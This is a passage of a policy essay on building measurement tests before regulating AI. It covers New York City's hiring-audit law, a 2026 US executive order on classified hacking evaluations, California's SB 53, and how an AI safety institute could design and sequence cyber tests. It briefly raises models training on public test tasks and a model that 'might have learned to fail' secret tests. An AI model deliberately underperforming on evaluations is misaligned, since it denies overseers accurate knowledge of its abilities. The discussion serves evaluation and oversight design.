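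The Commission would have its easiest case against a developer that had run no cyber evaluation. A developer that had run a weak evaluation could reply that no standard defines a good one, and a court would then have to work out what the state of the art was.

### New York's formula for fair hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs or promotions. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

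The measurement was not new. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool puts forward 120 of 400 male applicants and 72 of 300 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. If the tool scores applicants instead of choosing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

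Federal agencies have used this comparison since 1978 and generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues under other laws.

Like any measurement, the ratio is uncertain. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 1.03, so the tool might be treating women much worse than men or no worse. With few applicants, the ratio is hardly usable. If only 25 women had applied and the tool had put forward six, their ratio would also be 0.80, but putting forward one more woman would raise it to 0.93 and one fewer would lower it to 0.67. The city doesn't require auditors to publish the interval, though it lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

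The ratio also measures only one kind of fault. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 but would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still score well.

### Who has to publish

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it doesn't cover every hiring tool. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters merely consider the score doesn't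 have to publish anything, and nobody outside the company can easily check whether that decision is right.

An employer with a bad ratio has a strong reason to reach that conclusion. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with the law and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors settled those questions among themselves.

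The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

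Enforcement that depends on complaints was always likely to fail, because applicants usually learn that software has scored them from the notice that the employer is supposed to give. An employer that gives no notice therefore also hides the violation. The city had a workable formula but no way to establish who had to apply it, a problem that better statistics would not have solved.

### Sixty days to build a hacking test

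In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, in consultation with other officials. The test does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

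A developer may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access so they can strengthen their defences. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Thirty days is about the same as the 20 working days in the European code, and would be far too short for an uplift study like the biology trial with 153 novices.

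Hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to test, but the public tests were ceasing to challenge the best models as the agencies started work. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the industry's safety association, names Anthropic's Mythos as the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking problems. The Next Web (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, on evaluations meant to last years that "are saturated in months". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was building a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would measure whether a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, was possible and how much harm it could lead to.

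A saturated test could still serve as a threshold, but nearly every new model would soon reach it, and the government would have to examine them all or raise the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order also relied on existing budgets, did not define a covered frontier model and left unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark. By comparison, the European soot programme needed several years to turn laboratory instruments into a legal test.

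### A framework few people have read

The White House met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to an official, the framework for working with developers was complete, but the administration would not release it. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone.

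On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes all open models, which anyone can download and modify, even those with strong hacking abilities. During the review, the developer must restrict its employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they would release. That makes the test result more relevant, but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

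The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, such as which models it covers and who has seen it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, sued several agencies in September to get it released, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies outside the briefings might not take part because they know too little about the framework.

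In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office had already raised reports that the NIST centre had been told to stop publishing its own findings.

### The NSA as examiner and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it warns that outside experts cannot catch errors. Car makers could use other engineers' written criticisms of the J963 crash-test dummy in court, but a developer that disputes the NSA's result may not have seen the test.

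The label could matter even to a company that declines to join the programme. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote on X, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The executive order attaches no penalty to the label. But in June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily, so companies may well worry about what a label could lead to. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

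The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the testing would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose judgement is in question.

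There is a good case for keeping parts of the test secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, which is mostly critical, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data. A column in Semafor defends the framework by arguing that hardly anyone expects the government to certify a model as safe, and that early access instead gives it a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private anyway.

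If that is the purpose, the public needs the results less. But the NSA would then be judging models partly as tools for its own work, and it has reason to want as many as it can get. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

The case for keeping the test tasks secret is strong, but the case for keeping the rules secret is much weaker. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker. But in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) he sees no reason to hide what "covered" and "state of the art" mean or what criteria the testers use. A hacker would learn almost nothing from these. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model that scored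 just above the threshold would score below it if the NSA ran the test again.

### Laws that ask for disclosure

California took a different approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. New York State passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which gives developers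 72 hours to report an incident.

The state can decide who is covered by SB 53 without measuring danger. Revenue is in the company's accounts, and the number of training calculations can be found by multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second do 10¹⁹ a second together, so they reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Two engineers with the same records should get much the same answer, which is not true of most AI evaluations.

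That number measures the calculations that went into a model, which is an imperfect guide to its ability because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ in 2025 would need only about 10²⁵ in 2027, and a developer could build it without coming under the law. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts.

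The duty to report incidents requires some measurement, but mostly of harm that has already happened. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gomez and others, in a study described by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, or requires companies to report near misses. Reports of near misses would be the most useful ones for anyone designing a test, because they show what could go wrong before anyone is hurt.

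SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to add safeguards when a model passes a certain test becomes enforceable in California. The law does not require any particular evaluation or set a score that a model must not reach. This lets the state enforce the company's own limit without having to set one. It also gives the company a reason to promise little, or to describe its tests so loosely that nobody could prove it had broken a promise.

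Under New York City's hiring law, every employer that publishes an audit reports the same ratio, so a job seeker can compare two companies, but nobody can tell which employers should have published one. Under SB 53, by contrast, it is fairly clear who must publish, but each developer chooses its own tests and how to describe the results. If two developers both rate their models' cyber risk as acceptable, a reader cannot tell from those ratings which model is more capable of hacking.

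## How can an AI safety institute sequence research and requirements?

To compare how good two developers' models are at hacking, a regulator needs a test that neither developer chose. An AI safety institute can write that test, and past cases suggest a sequence of steps for basing a legal limit on it. The table gives the condition for moving on from each step and separates what past cases support from what is only inference about AI.

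| Step | Move on when | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quantity | Outside specialists agree on whether a given result counts | Cases: Europe's soot programme defined a "solid particle", while the THC laws used whatever laboratories already reported |
| Require access, records and incident reports | No need to wait; start alongside the definition | Partly cases: the EPA collected years of particle readings before enforcing its limit. That developers' records would be as useful is inference |
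| Publish a method | A laboratory that didn't write it can run it from the text | Cases: the J963 dummy fell short of this |
| Run an interlaboratory study | The scatter is small beside the gap between products that should pass and fail | Cases: the travelling Peugeot |
| Require the test, report only | Results show where most products fall | Cases: Europe's road test. The right length for AI is inference |
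| Set a limit with a stated allowance for error | Someone other than the tester has chosen the number | Cases: mattresses, cigarettes |
| Review by a fixed date | The review ends, and any new test goes back through the earlier steps | Cases: the conformity factor. Reviewing an AI test more than once a year is inference |

A legislature can set the dates for all of this at the start. It should also specify what happens if the institute misses one, which the hormone-screening law did not do.

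### Access before tests

Developers already give some outsiders access, on terms the developers set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to protect details that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but readers can't check the conclusions without the missing evidence.

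METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A law could go further by letting the institute see everything, protect trade secrets, and publish a list of the kinds of evidence it withheld.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Tracking computing power is close to bookkeeping, but the other two measures depend on judgement, and METR found that much of the evidence on research speed had several plausible readings. A regulator would therefore do better to require the underlying logs and accounts than a finished score, so that it could recalculate the score when someone finds a better formula.

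Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. This arrangement resembles the embedded teams Taylor wants, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

### A hacking test: what to measure

Britain's AISI has already done much of the work of defining its tests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains why the institute moved from capture-the-flag puzzles to simulated networks. The puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and they hardly represented the monitoring that real defenders do. The team started from models of how an attack might cause harm and designed networks to match.

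A legal definition might be the share of attempts in which a model starts from an ordinary employee's account and takes control of a hardened company network within a fixed budget, with its safeguards off and no human help. This leaves out how the attacker got the account. AISI has also acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, the hardened network AISI reported on in December 2026, had no defenders either. The definition should state these limits, because a high score would then mean that the model can break into a well-built network that nobody is watching.

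The time limit matters as much as the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. If each run had been stopped after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most five of those 11, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs. A legal threshold of 50% would then have separated two models that both solved the test in every completed run. Like the weights in the car emissions test, the cut-off looks like a technical detail but decides who is covered.

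### How many runs, on how many networks

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about other networks, because repeated runs on one network don't show how results vary between networks. Each run takes few resources, but AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. One team would need more than four years to build ten such networks. Five institutes building two each could finish in ten months, so the international network of institutes would be useful.

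Suppose the institute tests a model 20 times, twice on each of ten networks, and the legislature wants extra duties to apply to any model that would succeed at least half the time. The institute could set the trigger at six successes. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would fall short of the trigger about 2% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would reach it about once in 90 such tests, and one with a rate of 20% about once in five. Runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise the 2% figure to perhaps 4%.

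This trigger deliberately gives the public the benefit of the doubt, whereas Europe's conformity factor gave it to car makers. I think the reversal is justified when the consequence is a duty to add safeguards, because a needless safeguard does far less harm than a missed danger, and weak testing already lowers scores. It would be hard to justify if the consequence were a fine or a ban.

### How closely institutes must agree

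Two institutes that each run the same model 20 times will often count different numbers of successes. If the model's true success rate is 50%, their counts can differ by as many as six through chance alone, so seven successes at one institute and 13 at the other would not indicate a problem. It would be unreasonable to demand closer agreement from 20 runs. New York's cigarette rule similarly allowed repeat results to differ by 19 percentage points.

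The interlaboratory study therefore needs many more runs than the routine test. If two institutes each do 100 runs, their results should be within about 14 points of each other, and a larger gap would suggest that one of them is doing something different. The institutes also need reference models that never change, to serve the same purpose as the Peugeot. An open model works well because every institute can run the same files. For a very strong reference model, a developer would probably have to agree to keep an old version available.

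A sensible requirement is that all the institutes agree on the verdict for each of two reference models, one weak and one strong, and that their scores for a medium-strength model differ by no more than chance would explain. Each institute should also build at least some of the networks from the written specification instead of copying the files. Copied networks would hide setup errors like the one in Zero Energy, just as the shared counter in the soot study hid differences between instruments.

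### From reporting to a limit

After that, developers would have to run the test on each new top model and report the result, but no limit would apply yet. Six months might be enough, since few companies build such models. This stage would mainly show how many models land near the trigger. Results on Zero Energy were all or nothing, with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failing every attempt. If that pattern held on other networks, even a fairly rough test could support a limit, as particle counting did for diesels.

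The institute should publish the error rates for several possible triggers, and a regulator with legal authority should choose among them after public comment. The work on mattresses was divided this way, but the American order on hacking tests gives both jobs to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists modelled its plan for outside assessors on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

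Models may beat the test before any of this is finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", but OpenAI's models solved it the first time they tried. The rule should state in advance that every model that beats the test stays covered. It could also automatically cover a developer's later and more capable models, so that the institute can build a harder test instead of testing models that it already expects to beat the current one.

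A test with tasks at several levels of difficulty can also keep measuring progress after models solve the easier ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy tasks, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Both it and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels don't match how difficult the tasks are for models. Before writing "Hard" into a rule, a regulator would have to reorder the tasks by how often reference models solve them.

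### Dummies took a decade, and models change within months

NHTSA started building prototypes of its new female dummy in 2015 and still has no limit for it. An AI safety institute has less time because models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how fast the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, task length would more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy and grow about 34-fold during a two-year rulemaking.

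One remedy is an expiry date for each test. The newsletter Understanding AI uses MMLU, a general-knowledge test published in 2020, to show how question sets age. The best model scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, but scores have since flattened near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An expiry date would keep a regulator from relying on such a test once it no longer distinguishes between models. But if the whole requirement expires with the test, a late replacement leaves no rule, and developers gain from the delay. It is safer to let the test expire and keep the duty. A strict default in the meantime, such as treating every new top model as covered, would give developers a reason to want the replacement finished.

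A second remedy is to refresh the secret tasks. If an institute checks each new set of networks only against the last set, its measurements could drift, as the control tyres did in the treadwear test. The institute should run the frozen reference models on every set and compare the results with the original figures, at least until those models become too weak to be informative.

The most durable option is to write the process for updating the test into law, but not the test itself. The statute would set the quantity to be measured, how much notice developers get before a new version applies, and what applies by default if the institute is late. As in appliance law, it would also require the regulator to adjust the limit when a new test changes the scores. Otherwise the institute could tighten or loosen the law by picking harder or easier networks.

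When a US federal rule adopts an outside document, it normally adopts one named edition, so a later edition has no force until the agency amends the rule. Congress would have to authorise a quicker way to make new editions binding. Developers could complain that the requirements keep changing, but applying the version in force on the day they submit a model would meet most of that objection.

### Public and classified tiers

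If a hacking test were published, developers could train on its tasks and attackers could learn which techniques the government looks for. Taylor thinks this risk is manageable and wants CAISSI to add a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified process. He would start with biodefence, child safety and tracing synthetic material, where the NIST consortium already has working groups. He calls the classified hacking benchmark "a good first step", but his proposal does not extend the public tier to hacking.

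It seems workable for the institute to keep its current networks secret while publishing the definition, the budget, the number of runs, the trigger and the error rates. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and by 1 December had published the number of runs, the times and the costs, along with a technical report. Constantin reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Outsiders can dispute a result published in this detail, which they cannot do with the American threshold.

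The institute could also compare how the same models do on the public and secret networks. A model that did much better on the public ones would probably have trained on them, and one that did much worse might have learned to fail them. Once the institute has retired a secret network and software makers have fixed any real flaws that models found in it, the institute could move the network to the public tier so that outsiders can recheck old verdicts. Past cases in vehicle and fire testing offer little guidance here, because a sofa maker who knows which burner the laboratory will use still has to make a sofa that resists it.

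### Getting a method into law

An institute with no legal power may produce a good method that nobody requires. NIST published its cigarette tests in 1993, and the first rule to use one took effect in a single state in 2004.

A statute can narrow that gap by requiring a regulator to respond to research. The US mine safety law of 1977 does this for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards but can't regulate them. When NIOSH recommends a mine safety rule, the Labor Secretary has 60 days to propose it, send it to an advisory committee or publish reasons for refusing. An AI law could set a similar deadline that starts when the institute publishes a method together with its interlaboratory results. A duty to respond doesn't guarantee quick or full adoption, though. NIOSH recommended halving the limit on coal dust in 1995, and the regulator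 cut it by a quarter in 2014. The law would also have to apply to a specific regulator. The EU already has its AI Office, but Congress and the British Parliament would have to name one.

Purchasing is quicker because governments already buy a lot of AI. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. White House budget office memos from 2025 require federal agencies to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them afterwards and keep contracts from interfering with either, so an agency buying such a system could not have accepted the clause. Ho and colleagues consider these memos and their 2024 predecessors the most concrete evaluation requirements in federal law, but warn that any administration can rescind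 them.

Taylor proposes that a few agencies require suppliers to show which properties they tested, by what method and with what uncertainty. He cites as a precedent FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption products. NIST has run a programme to validate products against the standard since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating the market for trustworthy encryption products.

Requiring a test in federal purchasing contracts is a good way to get the method into use while a legislature debates, but it is a poor substitute for a law. The encryption precedent applies better to a model's reliability than to its dangers. An agency that buys weak encryption is harmed by it, so it has good reason to insist on the test, but it isn't harmed when somebody else uses the model behind its office assistant to attack a hospital. To address hacking, the contract would have to cover the company's most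 capable model as well as the product on sale, and it would still miss developers that don't want federal business.

### If-then commitments and other proposals

The idea of measuring AI before regulating it is several years old. In April 2023, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* called measurement tools "a necessary precursor for sensible AI policy" and asked Congress for $15 million and 22 more staff, partly to run a voluntary testbed like the one NIST already ran for face recognition. That September, Frazier's *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* proposed a body modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959. The institute changes its frontal crash tests as car makers learn to do well on them, and it can do this freely because its ratings aren't law. Its funders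 also lose money when cars crash. AI has no comparable insurers yet, so Frazier suggests alternatives such as a trust paid for by the largest developers.

Developers took a different route that autumn, when Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to what its models could do. Such promises became known as if-then commitments, because the company promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Sixteen companies made such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the resulting frameworks, in which developers name the dangerous abilities in advance and link their tests to decisions about development or release.

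These commitments start near the end of the sequence, by setting a limit and a consequence, and leave the test to the company. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking when it launched the model, and AISI's results on Zero Energy supported the rating. This was a good outcome, but it depended on OpenAI reporting against its own threshold and on AISI happening to have a hard enough test ready.

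They also tend to need tests that models fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that risk is below some ceiling, and they cannot show this if the model passes every available test. It suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved. In hacking, that would mean searching real software for unknown flaws, as FrontierCyber does, and then handling them responsibly.

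The newest version uses a general measure of progress instead of dangerous abilities. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

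| Step | Taylor | Frazier | Ho and colleagues | If-then commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the quantity | Starts with three subjects | Left to the consortium | Each agency, for each system | Each developer |
| Access and records | Embedded teams | Monitoring of developers | Testing rights in contracts | The developer's own |
| Publish a method | Yes | Yes | A choice of methods | Sometimes |
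| Compare laboratories | No | No | No | No |
| Report results before any limit | To government buyers | Public ratings | Regular agency reports | No |
| Set a limit | No | Left to regulators | Agencies set their own goals | Developers set their own |
| Review | No date | Continual, no date | Continual monitoring | When the developer chooses |

The two columns in which people set their own limits warrant caution. Ho and colleagues write that after a 1993 law made federal agencies set performance goals and report on them, many learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.

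All four leave out comparison between laboratories, which would not be expensive for hacking tests. If two institutes each ran three reference models 100 times apiece, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, model usage would cost about $100,000, or 1% of what CAISSI receives in a year. Staff time and the networks would cost far more.
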